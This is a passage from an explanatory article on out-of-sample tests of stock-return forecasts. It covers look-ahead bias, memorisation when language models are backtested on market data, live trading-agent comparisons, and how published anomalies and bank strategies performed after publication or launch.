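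Welch and Goyal agree that a full-sample test is more powerful if the model is correct and stable, but they use out-of-sample forecasts to check whether it is. In their simulations of stable relations, a predictor that was significant in-sample was also significant out-of-sample 67% to 85% of the time, depending on the predictor. The timing of the failures also suggests that low power isn't the cause. A regression on a stable relation should forecast badly at first, when it has little data, and improve later, but the actual regressions forecast well early and badly late.

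Francis Diebold, who helped develop a standard test for comparing forecasts, agreed with Inoue and Kilian on model selection in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015). He wrote that the test was for comparing forecasts, and that researchers who want to compare models have better methods that use the whole sample. He still thought simulated forecasts were useful for showing how models performed in particular historical episodes. Welch and Goyal's charts do this by showing how much the results depended on the oil shock.

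The result can also depend on where the test starts. The equity share of new financing had an out-of-sample R² of 2.0% when Welch and Goyal began forecasting 20 years into the data, but −1.0% when they began in 1965. For stock market variance, the later start raised the figure from −27.1% to −2.4% because it left out huge errors in 1930–1933. Trying several amounts of training data, or window sizes, and reporting the most favourable result is a form of searching, just like trying several predictors, but using only one may miss a pattern that others would reveal. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (2012), by Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue, addresses this problem with tests that examine a wide range of window sizes together and adjust the threshold for significance accordingly.

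Welch and Goyal note that a forecast can pass some of these significance tests even when its squared errors are larger than those of the historical average. The tests are of whether the true slope differs from zero, and they adjust for the errors that come from estimating it. An investor has to bear those errors, so a significant result with a negative R² is no reason to use the forecast.

### Later data in the code

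An out-of-sample test is not valid if it uses information from the future. Welch and Goyal give an example in a predictor called *cay*, which measures whether households consume more or less than their wealth and income would normally support. The normal level is calculated from coefficients that have to be estimated. When the coefficients were estimated from the whole sample, *cay* had an out-of-sample R² of 16.8% for yearly returns, by far the highest in the study. When they were estimated using only the data available at each date, the R² was −4.3%.

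Leland Farmer, Lawrence Schmidt and Allan Timmermann proposed in *Pockets of Predictability* (2023) that returns are predictable only in certain periods. Their method compares a forecast's recent accuracy with that of the historical average and uses the forecast only while it is more accurate. Nusret Cakici and colleagues later replicated the study and reported that the code had used later data, contrary to the method the article described. When they corrected the code, the evidence for such periods largely disappeared.

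A small error of this kind can produce a strong result from noise. Suppose a worthless forecast beats the average in some months and loses in others by chance. If the code selects months by the forecast's performance over a twelve-month window that includes the month itself, the forecast will seem to beat the average in those months by almost a quarter of a standard deviation. If the window ends one month earlier, the apparent advantage is zero.

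## Backtests of language models that have read about the test period

A programmer can correct code that uses later data. The problem is harder to fix in a language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text, because the later data are part of what it learned from. The training text ends at a date called the cutoff. Suppose a researcher gives a model with an October 2023 cutoff only the prices and headlines available on 19 February 2020 and asks it to choose shares. The researcher has withheld every later price, but the model's training text included many articles about the crash that followed.

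### How later events get into the test

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) states the problem formally. Let $\theta$ be the model's actual parameters, and $\theta_t$ the parameters that the same training would have produced from text up to date $t$. A backtest should measure forecasts made with $\theta_t$, but the researcher only sees forecasts made with $\theta$. In the paper's example, a model with parameters $\theta_t$ might classify a 2007 article about the housing market as optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative. The article contains nothing from the future, so checking the inputs would not reveal the leak.

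No set of answers from a model that has read about the test period can show what the model would have answered without having read about it. A correct forecast may come from skill or from recall, and a wrong one doesn't prove that the model lacked the information.

The most obvious way information from the test period leaks into a backtest is exact recall, such as when a model reproduces a share's closing price on a given day. A model may also have learned more generally that Nvidia prospered, which can bias its judgements even if it cannot reproduce any returns.

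The people who build the test know about later events too, and this can affect which stocks they include. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested trading agents, which are programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to buy and sell. The agents chose from 56 companies that are among America's largest today. Holding all 56 equally would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Over the 20 trading days after each decision, the shares the agents bought beat the fund by 1.01%, and the shares they sold beat it by 0.94%.

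*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), a companion paper on the same companies, checked 88 combinations of news type and holding period. Fourteen seemed to predict returns at the usual level of significance when returns were measured against the fund. The number fell to four, about what chance would produce, when returns were measured against the average of the 56 companies instead. Restricting the model can't remove this bias, because it comes from the choice of companies.

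### Recall tests and instructions to ignore later events

In a paper last revised in December 2025, Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023. They asked it for economic figures and share prices, giving the name and date for each, and showed it undated front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*.

| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
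|---|---|---|
| Daily direction of the S&P 500 | 80.6% correct | 45.7% correct |
| The same, given the two previous closing values | 80.8% correct | 54.4% correct |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Year of a day's headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |
| Exact date of a day's headlines | 47.0% correct | 7.9% correct |

Recall was better for large companies and recent years. For 2014–2023, the prices GPT-4o recalled implied the correct direction of the monthly price change 79.5% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 48.6% of the time for the smallest fifth.

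When the question included the two previous months' prices, accuracy was about 75% for companies of every size, both before and after the cutoff. Nobody can forecast the monthly direction of ordinary shares that well, so this version of the test probably has a flaw, and its results are not evidence of recall.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what happened later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked, for each quarter, whether American economic growth exceeded 2.5%. When the instruction appeared only in the background text that a developer sets, accuracy was 97.6% up to 2010 and 98.0% afterwards. After the model's real training cutoff it was 40%, although that figure rests on only six quarters.

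Repeating the instruction in the question itself had more effect. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 9 of the other 13 (69%). This could mean either that the model did not use the later figures or that it used them to imitate a less informed forecaster.

A model would also need to date each fact correctly to follow such an instruction. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study in which language models recalled the approximate dates of economic releases but were sometimes off by several days. The instruction is easy to add, but it doesn't make a backtest more trustworthy.

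### Hiding names and dates

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company and product names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". They asked GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, whether each headline was good or bad for the share price. Their strategy bought after good news, sold short after bad news and held each position for about a day. They tested it on two collections totaling more than 300,000 headlines from January 2015 to December 2022.

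Up to the model's training cutoff, trading on the anonymised headlines earned more than trading on the originals. Glasserman and Lin reason that recall of a share's next move can only help, so general knowledge about the company must have hurt returns more than recall helped them. They call this harm the distraction effect. For instance, a model that associates Google with success may classify a neutral announcement of a results date as good news. The effect was strongest for large companies. In the 15 months after the cutoff, the overall difference was no longer significant.

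This result reflects the balance between the two effects, so it does not show that recall was small. If GPT-3.5 could still recognise some companies, recall would also affect the anonymised results.

Later tests showed that long documents are hard to anonymize. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from managers' opening statements to investors on earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, as well as in 66% of calls by other large companies and 31% of calls by small ones. It rarely identified the right quarter, except for Apple.

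GPT-4o identified the company much less often from a single headline. For the largest tenth of companies, it named the right one 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing and 7.0% for always naming the company with the most headlines.

Anonymisation also removes information that an investor could legitimately use, such as what a company makes and who its customers are. If a model does badly on masked text, the researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks skill or the masking removed too much. An investor who plans to give the model real names would also be using a different system from the one tested.

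### Trading results before and after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading-agent designs, all running on GPT-4o. All five did worse after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. The Sharpe ratio of TradingAgents, in which copies of the model play different roles in a trading firm, fell by 56%.

Recall could cause such a fall, but so could selecting strategies that looked good on old data. In Rej and colleagues' model of an investment firm, that selection alone halved performance. The market may also have suited the agents less in the later period.

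A better design shows the same agent each event with and without names, using events from before and after the cutoff. Wang did this in the companion paper, published in November 2026, with 598 earnings announcements from 2020, 2022 and 2026. About two days before each announcement, the agents decided whether to buy the share, sell it short or do nothing.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a cutoff in January 2025, gave the clearest evidence of recall. Before the cutoff, knowing the names raised its profit by 30.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per announcement, with a 95% interval from 16.5 to 46.2. After the cutoff, knowing the names lowered its profit by 22.0 basis points, with an interval from −44.9 to +0.2. The change between the two periods is almost four standard errors, which is hard to explain by luck even though it was the largest of several such comparisons. For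 the three other models in this comparison, knowing the names never changed the profit by more than 7 basis points.

Wang also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only the company's ticker symbol and the dates. The model correctly predicted the direction of the share's move for 59.2% of the 461 announcements before its cutoff in February 2026 and 53.3% of the 137 afterwards. The first figure is clearly better than a coin toss, but the drop is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it would be weak evidence of recall by itself. The stronger evidence is that the model scored 59.2% without any information about the company's situation.

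Recall does not always lead to profit. In Wang's other paper, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses about how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. But its forecasts for comparable windows were no better with real names than without them. Across 43 pairs of runs with different models, agents that saw the names earned 1.3 percentage points more but also took more market risk.

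Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a statistical test for cases where recall does affect forecasts. They first estimate the probability $p$ that the model recalls whether a share rose or fell. They then regress the return $r$ on the model's signal $s$, this probability and the product of the two. In its simplest form the regression is

$$r = a + bs + cp + d\,sp + \varepsilon$$

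If $d$ is positive, the signal predicts returns best where the model is most likely to recall them, which suggests that recall contributes to the result. A value near zero is less informative, because a different question might have shown that the model can recall more.

### Models trained only on earlier text

The most direct remedy is to train a model from scratch only on text up to a given date. *MemGuard-Alpha* mentions one such effort, DatedGPT, and Wang cites NoLBERT, a model that turns news into numerical topics and was trained only on text written before 1996. If the documents are dated correctly, such a model cannot have memorized later events, and a researcher can test it on many years of history.

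A walk-forward test that refits every January would need a new language model for each year. In 2023, Glasserman and Lin considered this infeasible for large models and expected it to remain so for the foreseeable future. Models for the early years also have much less text to learn from. If a small model trained on text up to 2010 forecasts badly, a much larger one trained in 2026 might still do well.

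A document's date can also be wrong, for example when someone updates a web page without changing its date. The researcher still chooses the companies, prompts and trading rules knowing what happened during the test period.

### Waiting for new data

The remaining option is to test only on data from after the cutoff. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, the only reliable ways to measure a language model's forecasting ability are to use a model from the series above or to test on these later data.

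Such tests are short. The six models in Wang's benchmark have cutoffs from December 2023 to June 2026, and its data end on 11 November 2026. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest and oldest of the six, has the longest clean record. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the latest cutoff, has about five months. By the formula for detecting a Sharpe ratio, five months of data are enough to detect only an annual ratio above 4.

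Some researchers report a long test from before the model's training cutoff and check it with a short one from afterwards. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that this check usually cannot distinguish skill from recall. For example, to reliably detect a fall in GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 59% to 53%, Wang would need about 1,100 independent announcements on each side of the cutoff. The 56 companies make about 224 announcements a year, so collecting enough after the cutoff would take about five years.

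A test on data from after the model's training cutoff can still be pseudo-out-of-sample, because the researcher may have designed the agent after seeing the test period. A live test avoids this problem, but a model released later cannot be tested live on the same days. LiveTradeBench, a live comparison from 2025, lasted 50 days.

### Trading comparisons from 2026

The best evidence from 2026 comes from Wang's two papers and two others. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on live systems that their own company, DX Research Group, operated. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) test whether extra reasoning by the model improves its trades. They use data from 2024, before GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff, so the test is not live and the model may have read about the period.

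| Test | Length | Approximate number of bets | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, weekly trading | 217 trading days to 11 November 2026 | 43 decision dates, at most 10 shares held | S&P 500 fund, all 56 shares, simple trading rules |
| Wang, earnings and bad news | From July 2026 | 75 announcements, 53 sharp falls | Buying every time |
| Barton and colleagues, crypto tokens | 21 days, February–March 2026 | 12 tokens | None |
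| Barton and colleagues, crypto futures | 69 days, June–August 2026 | 6,400 positions closed by 24 July, worth about 1,000 independent ones | 1,961 other accounts on the same exchange |
| Barton and colleagues, replayed decisions | 7 days, replayed in June 2026 | 416 situations | Best achievable result |
| Chen and Wang, extra reasoning | 241 dates in 2024 | About 48 separate five-day periods | Same model with little or no reasoning |

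In the weekly trading test, the models' average returns for 2026 ranged from −0.6% to 8.1% when names were hidden. The S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%, and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%. Wang found no significant alpha in any of the 91 runs, which also covered 2020 and 2022. Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to the market and to common investing styles does not explain.

Results on this test vary too much between runs to rank the models. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. The best result in 2026 came from one run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the worst from three runs of Llama 3.2 3B. The 8.7-point gap between them is only about 1.6 standard errors, even though it is the largest among the 15 possible pairs of models.

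More runs would reduce this noise, but every run covers the same ten months, so a model that happened to favour the year's winning shares would keep its high rank however many times Wang repeated the test. Taking more market risk also tends to raise a model's rank when the market rises. In 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash's portfolio moved about 0.7% for each 1% move in the market, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Luna's.

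The test of earnings announcements and bad news has the cleanest data, because every event came after every model's cutoff. Buying before all 75 announcements lost an average of 61.2 basis points per trade. Of 34 versions of the agents, one made a profit two standard errors above zero, which is about what luck would produce. After the 53 sharp falls, none of the agents that reasoned in several steps made a significant profit. Each model ran only once, and Wang does not rank them.

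The live token contest used real money, but its 3,505 accounts all ran the same model on 12 tokens, so they were not independent tests. At one point, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. The median account paid a 2.3% fee on every trade and ended with about half its starting value. Because the contest used only one model, it cannot show which model is best.

The futures accounts traded at live prices, mostly with paper money. They lost $217,000 in seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over the last four days, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for the other accounts on the exchange. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions as independent makes confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the nine-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so the seven-week loss is better evidence that the agents had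 no edge.

Barton and colleagues also measured how much results vary by chance. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. In another check, moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain.

The replay put three models in the same 416 situations and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available one. The average shortfalls ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, and none of the differences was significant. One model cost $8.25 to run and another, Claude Fable 5, cost $203.61. This gives a user choosing between those two a reason to start with the cheaper one, but seven days are too few to show that they trade equally well.

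Chen and Wang kept the data, prompts and trading rules fixed and changed only how much reasoning each model did before scoring 100 shares. They tested a portfolio that was long the ten highest-scoring shares and short the ten lowest, with each position held for five days. They ran each of three models on three kinds of input: numerical data, news that named the companies, and masked news. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain from more reasoning. The largest estimate was +6.2 basis points a day, with an interval from −7.2 to +19.6.

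With masked news, extra reasoning changed the daily return of the model DeepSeek-Flash by an estimated +1.4 basis points over the full year. A smaller test on 48 selected dates gave an estimate of −9.0. The result was negative in all three repetitions, but they used the same dates, so they are not independent evidence about the market.

Chen and Wang decided in advance that a gain of 0.25 basis points a day would be worth having. Even in their most precise comparison, the standard error was about 2.2 basis points. With that much noise, reliably detecting a gain of 0.25 basis points would take nearly 600 years of trading.

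## How published and marketed strategies performed afterwards

We can learn little about one strategy from a few months of live trading. But academics have published hundreds of trading rules since the 1970s and banks have sold thousands, so we can compare their backtests with how they performed afterwards.

Unlike withheld history, returns earned after a rule was chosen could not have influenced the choice, and combining many rules reduces the noise. The best-known study covers 97 predictors whose returns have an average correlation of only 0.033. By the formula for correlated assets, they are equivalent to about 23 independent strategies, so thirteen years of returns on each provide about as much information as 300 years of returns on one. That is enough to measure the average decline, but not to identify which of the 97 still work.

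Some biases remain. The people who collect the records may never see the rules that their owners abandoned. The records mostly cover the same years, so one poor decade for a style of investing lowers many of them together. Most academic records are also simulations, in which a researcher applies the published rule to later prices without paying trading costs or moving the market.

### Returns before and after publication

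McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Their data end in 2013.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.58% | – |
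| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% | 58% |

The simple averages imply falls of 31% and 55%. The estimates in the last column differ slightly because they come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns. The data clearly show that returns fell after publication but did not disappear.

Returns fell most for the predictors that had the highest original returns. If a predictor's original return was one standard deviation above average, its monthly return between the end of the sample and publication fell by 0.21 percentage points more than the average predictor's. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but so would traders who heard about the best predictors before publication.

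### Data mining or trading

If part of a published return was luck, that part should disappear as soon as the sample ends. McLean and Pontiff therefore use the 26% fall in returns between the end of the sample and publication to estimate the effect of data mining. They call this estimate an upper bound because some traders learn of a result before publication, and their trading would also lower returns. Drafts appeared on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, about a year before publication on average. The bound could still be too low if market conditions happened to favour these predictors in the years before publication.

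They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it, which lowered the returns. This assumes that nothing else lowered returns between the two periods. But trading costs fell and hedge funds grew over the same decades, so returns might have fallen even if no investors had read the research.

To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared published and not-yet-published predictors in the same months. The estimated falls in monthly return were then 0.179 percentage points before publication and 0.310 after it. The difference, which they can link to publication, is 23% of the original return rather than 32%.

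There is also direct evidence that investors traded on published predictors. After a predictor was published, short selling increased in the shares it ranked lowest, relative to those it ranked highest. Its returns also became more correlated with those of other published predictors and less correlated with those of unpublished ones. Selection bias would not cause either change.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested the role of publication by comparing 200 published predictors with about 29,000 ratios that a computer formed from company accounts without any theory. For each predictor, they selected the ratios whose average returns were at least two standard errors from zero in the same sample period. After the samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the selected ratios kept 51%.

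Nobody had published most of these ratios, so it is hard to attribute their decline to journal readers. Traders may still have caused it, because many of the ratios resemble published predictors and investment firms can run the same search. Chen and colleagues also tracked the 20 groups of ratios with the strongest results in 1963–1980. The groups' average return did not fall in 1981–2004, but in 2005–2022 it was only 40% of its 1963–1980 level. This timing looks more like a change in the whole market than a separate reaction to each article.

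The same study casts doubt on the idea that returns last longer when they compensate investors for risk than when they come from mispricing. The original articles attributed 18% of the predictors to risk, 59% to mispricing and the rest to no clear cause. After the samples ended, the risk-based predictors did no better than the computer's ratios and may have done worse. There were only about 36 of them, but their record gives investors little reason to favor a predictor because a journal article attributes its returns to risk.

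In *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021), Falck and Rej, who worked for Capital Fund Management, and Thesmar looked for warning signs visible before publication. They rebuilt 72 published strategies from American data and kept the 60 with an original Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3. Sharpe ratios were about 43% lower after publication, close to the 50% discount usual in the industry.

The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in how much the ratios fell. Each later year added five percentage points to the expected fall, so the expected fall was 50 points larger for a strategy published in 2005 than for one published in 1995. Three measures of fragility explained another 15%. One was the number of steps needed to calculate the predictor, and the other two measured how much the backtest depended on a few shares or observations. Measures of how easily investors could trade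 the strategy explained almost no additional variation.

The result for fragility favours overfitting as an explanation, but the effect of publication year is ambiguous because later researchers may have searched harder or traders may have reacted faster. The data also end in 2014, so the entire post-publication record of a strategy published in 2005 comes from years when Chen and colleagues found weak returns almost everywhere.

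### The replication dispute

Economists also disagree about how many published predictors were sound to begin with. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) tested 452 anomalies, meaning patterns in returns that standard theory does not explain. Of these, 65% missed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and 82% missed a threshold of 2.78 that allows for the number of tests. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) reported that 82.4% of the factors it studied did replicate. A factor here is a portfolio that buys shares with one characteristic and sells short those without it.

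Both studies mainly use American shares and many of the same predictors. Jensen and colleagues show how they get from one result to the other:

| Step | Share of factors that are significant |
|---|---|
| Result of Hou and colleagues | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more factors, different portfolios | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that were not significant in the original studies | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
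| Add a standard correction for many tests | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian model instead of that correction | 82.4% |

The largest step is the change from raw returns to alpha, measured here against the market alone. Suppose a factor earns 0.1% a month and tends to lose 0.5% when the market gains 1%. If the market earns 0.6% a month above the safe rate, the factor's alpha is 0.4% a month. An investor who already holds the market would value this factor, although its raw return could easily be indistinguishable from zero.

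How the portfolios are built matters almost as much. Hou and colleagues weight each share by the company's size, so a few very large companies can dominate a portfolio. Jensen and colleagues cap the weight of the largest companies and compare the top and bottom thirds of shares instead of the top and bottom tenths.

Their Bayesian model starts by assuming that a typical factor has no alpha, which pulls every estimate towards zero. It groups the factors into 13 themes and treats the success of similar factors, at home and abroad, as evidence for each one. In the American data, the precision gained from this evidence exactly offsets the pull towards zero. When they allow for unpublished failures, the replication rate falls only to between 79.8% and 81.5%. Kelly and Pedersen both work for AQR.

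Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, followed the original methods and reproduced the published results for 98% of the 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers. They also noted that the 452 anomalies of Hou and colleagues come from only 240 characteristics, many tested with several holding periods, and that only 118 of the 240 originally had clear evidence behind them.

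The treatment of tiny companies explains much of the remaining difference. According to Chen and Zimmermann, Hou and colleagues' failure rate on the original sample periods drops from about 65% to 43% when tiny companies count as much as large ones. The stricter test gives tiny companies less weight. This makes it more relevant to an investor with a billion dollars, who cannot buy many of their shares, than to whether the original researchers reported their results correctly.

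Reproducing a result in its original sample also reproduces the luck in it, so even a 98% replication rate does not predict later performance. In Jensen and colleagues' data, the average alpha fell from 0.49% a month in the original samples to 0.26% afterwards, a decline of 47%. Their model implies that noise in the original estimates should have caused a decline of only about 10%.

### Earlier decades

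Returns from before the original sample period are useful because traders could not yet have read the article. If those returns are also lower than in the sample, trading after publication cannot explain that earlier gap.

Jensen and colleagues had at least five years of data from before the original study's sample period for 102 American factors, and at least five years from after it for 115. Among the factors that were significant in the original studies, 82.6% had positive returns in the earlier period and 83.3% in the later one. If the original results had been pure luck, about half would have been positive in each period. The factors are correlated, so they provide fewer than a hundred independent confirmations, but luck alone is still a poor explanation for these results.

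They also measured how much of the difference in alpha between factors persisted outside the original sample. If one factor's original alpha was a full percentage point higher than another's, it was on average 0.57 points higher in the earlier period and 0.26 points higher in the later one. Noise alone would have reduced the difference only to about 0.9 points. The drop to 0.57 suggests some data mining, although markets before the sample may also have worked differently. The lower figure for the later period suggests that trading or a change in the market also played a part.

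Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts, whom Jensen and colleagues quote, read the early evidence less favourably. They concluded in 2018 that most anomalies based on company accounts are probably artefacts of data snooping.

### Other countries

Researchers discovered most of these predictors in American data, so foreign markets offer another test. Jensen and colleagues extended their factors to 93 countries and found alphas of similar size outside the United States. Fewer of the foreign alphas were individually significant, mainly because foreign records are shorter. But the foreign returns come largely from the same decades as the American ones, so they cannot show whether a factor would keep working after a change that affected every market.

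Falck and colleagues at first found a much worse result, with Sharpe ratios about 90% lower abroad. But foreign markets have fewer shares to bet on, and moving from 4,500 independent bets to 500 would divide the Sharpe ratio by three even if the predictor worked equally well. After adjusting for size, they found a decline of between 25% and 50%. The adjusted figure is a better measure of how well the predictor works, but someone who can invest only in Hong Kong would get the unadjusted Sharpe ratio.

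The results from China are less encouraging. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* applies methods like those of Hou and colleagues to 469 variables in mainland Chinese shares. About 83% produced no significant difference in returns, and the failure rate was 84% when measured by alpha instead of raw returns. China's modern exchanges opened only in 1990, so the price history is short and a test can easily miss a real effect. Even with thirty years of data, a predictor with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3 would be significant less than 40% of the time.

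Evidence from foreign markets also bears on the cause of the decline. According to Jensen and colleagues, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller found in 2020 that the United States was the only country where returns reliably fell after publication. Data mining could explain this, because researchers chose predictors that had done well in American data, where luck could have inflated their returns, and did not select them on foreign data. Trading could also explain it, if the investors who read the research traded mainly in America.

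### What an investor could have collected

The half of the return that remains after publication is an average before trading costs. Chen and Zimmermann cite work by Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov, who found that the gap between buying and selling prices eliminates most of it.

Investors also have to decide how much to put into a strategy before they know how well it will do. The usual alpha measures the gain from combining an anomaly with the market index in the best proportions, which are known only afterwards. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, studied 177 anomalies and found that the average alpha after publication was clearly positive by this measure, with a t-statistic of 9.4. When they fixed the proportions using only data from before publication, it was close to zero, with a t-statistic of 0.4.

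A made-up example shows how a good strategy can become useless in this way. The market has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and an uncorrelated anomaly with the same volatility has a ratio of 0.8 in its backtest. The best mix therefore holds twice as much of the anomaly as of the market. If the anomaly's ratio then falls to 0.2, the mix has a ratio of 0.36, lower than the market's 0.4. An investor who knew the anomaly's true ratio would have held twice as much of the market as of the anomaly, for a ratio of 0.45. Gonçalves and colleagues add that investors who combined many anomalies and scaled back their estimates could still have gained.

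### Strategies sold by banks

Banks sell rule-based strategies to pension funds and other large investors and advertise them with backtests. The launch date is on record and the bank usually cannot change the rules afterwards, so it is easy to separate the backtested returns from the live ones.

In a 2017 journal article, Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 alternative beta strategies from 15 investment banks. According to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), a summary of an earlier version, the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live performance. The median fall in a strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73%. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years.

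Selection alone could produce a fall of this size. Over 10.7 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31, so a backtested ratio of 1.20 is 2.9 standard errors above a true ratio of 0.31. By the formula for the best of many backtests, a bank would expect a gap this large if it tried about 300 independent variants of equal quality and launched the best. Nobody knows how many variants the banks tried, but the ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest, as expected if complex strategies give designers more to adjust.

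The sample also has a selection problem. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the researchers started with a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept those that were unique and had enough data. If banks withdrew failing strategies early, those strategies were the most likely to be excluded for lack of data, and the true fall in performance would be larger than the reported one.

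Weak strategies can still be useful when combined. In *Alternative Beta Live*, LeCompte summarises a 2019 follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh on 349 live strategies from 17 banks. As a group, the strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 from 2008 to 2017. A large group of strategies with individual ratios of 0.31 would reach that level if their average correlation were about 0.12. But the group's excess return was only 0.80% a year before fees, so an investor would have needed to borrow heavily and pay very little in fees to benefit much.

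### Liu's study of 1,726 strategies

The largest study of this kind, *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, April 2026), examined 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions launched and sold between 2009 and 2025. Liu works for Resonanz Capital, a Frankfurt asset manager that supplied the data. According to the paper, the firm had no part in designing the tests.

Liu compared returns just before and just after launch, rescaled so that every strategy had a volatility of 10%:

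| Window on each side of launch | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.6% a year | 1.5% a year | −2.1 points |
| 12 months | 4.1% a year | 1.0% a year | −3.1 points |

Dividing these returns by 10 gives Sharpe ratios, so the average ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10 over the 12-month windows. This drop is not comparable with the 73% fall in the earlier study, which used the whole backtest, because the table includes only the last year or half-year of each of Liu's backtests, which average 13.7 years.

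The study includes no strategies that the institutions considered but never launched. The measured decline therefore seems likely to overstate the decline among all candidates, because institutions presumably rejected candidates with poor backtests, whose low backtested returns left less room for decline. Liu draws the opposite conclusion from the omission, that the measured decline is a lower bound. The missing candidates matter less to an investor, who can buy only what the institutions launched. All returns are before trading costs and fees, so investors' actual results were worse.

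Liu also found that, among strategies of the same type and launch year, an extra 10 percentage points of return in the year before launch went with an extra 1.4 points in the year after. One year of returns is very noisy, so a weak relation is unsurprising. Even if the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and never changed, the extra return after launch could not exceed 2 points.

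When Liu measured live returns relative to other strategies of the same type, the 1.4 points fell to 0.34. Liu concludes that a marketed backtest mostly reflects good conditions for that type of strategy and contains little information about the strategy itself.

The reduction of three quarters is probably exaggerated. Liu rescaled the raw returns to 10% volatility but not the returns relative to peers. For a strategy with 5% volatility, that difference in scaling alone would halve the figure. The t-statistics, which don't depend on scaling, fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6. Liu also reports that adding the benchmark's return to the regression as a control left the original figure almost unchanged, as one would expect if much of the reduction came from scaling.

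Liu's other main finding is that returns tended to fall after launch when a strategy's type had recently done well. Liu sorted the strategies by how their type's performance in the year before launch compared with its long-run average. Returns rose by about 0.8 points in the lowest fifth and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two highest fifths.

Part of this gap is automatic, because a strategy launched after a hot year starts from a high level and falls further by returning to average. Liu offers a regression as a stronger test, which explains the change in a strategy's return relative to its peers from before launch to after. Its positive coefficient of 0.716 means that strategies launched in hot periods held up better, not worse, against their peers. The grouped results are still a good reason to distrust a backtest that ends in a boom, but they do not establish that strategies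 launched in hot periods go on to do worse than others.

Liu also proposes a rule for discounting backtests. It multiplies the last year's return by 0.137 and subtracts 5 points for every standard deviation by which the strategy's type has been running above average. A strategy that earned 12% after a boom of 1.5 standard deviations would have an expected return of −5.9%. The penalty looks too large even on Liu's figures. If booms and slumps follow a bell curve, the hottest and coldest fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a gap of roughly 5 points between them implies a penalty of just under 2 points per standard deviation.

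Volatility carried over much better than returns, as we would expect from Merton's result. It was higher after launch than before for 49% of the strategies, about what chance would produce. The largest loss from a peak was worse after launch for 54%, which is slightly above half but statistically significant.

### Quantopian's 888 algorithms

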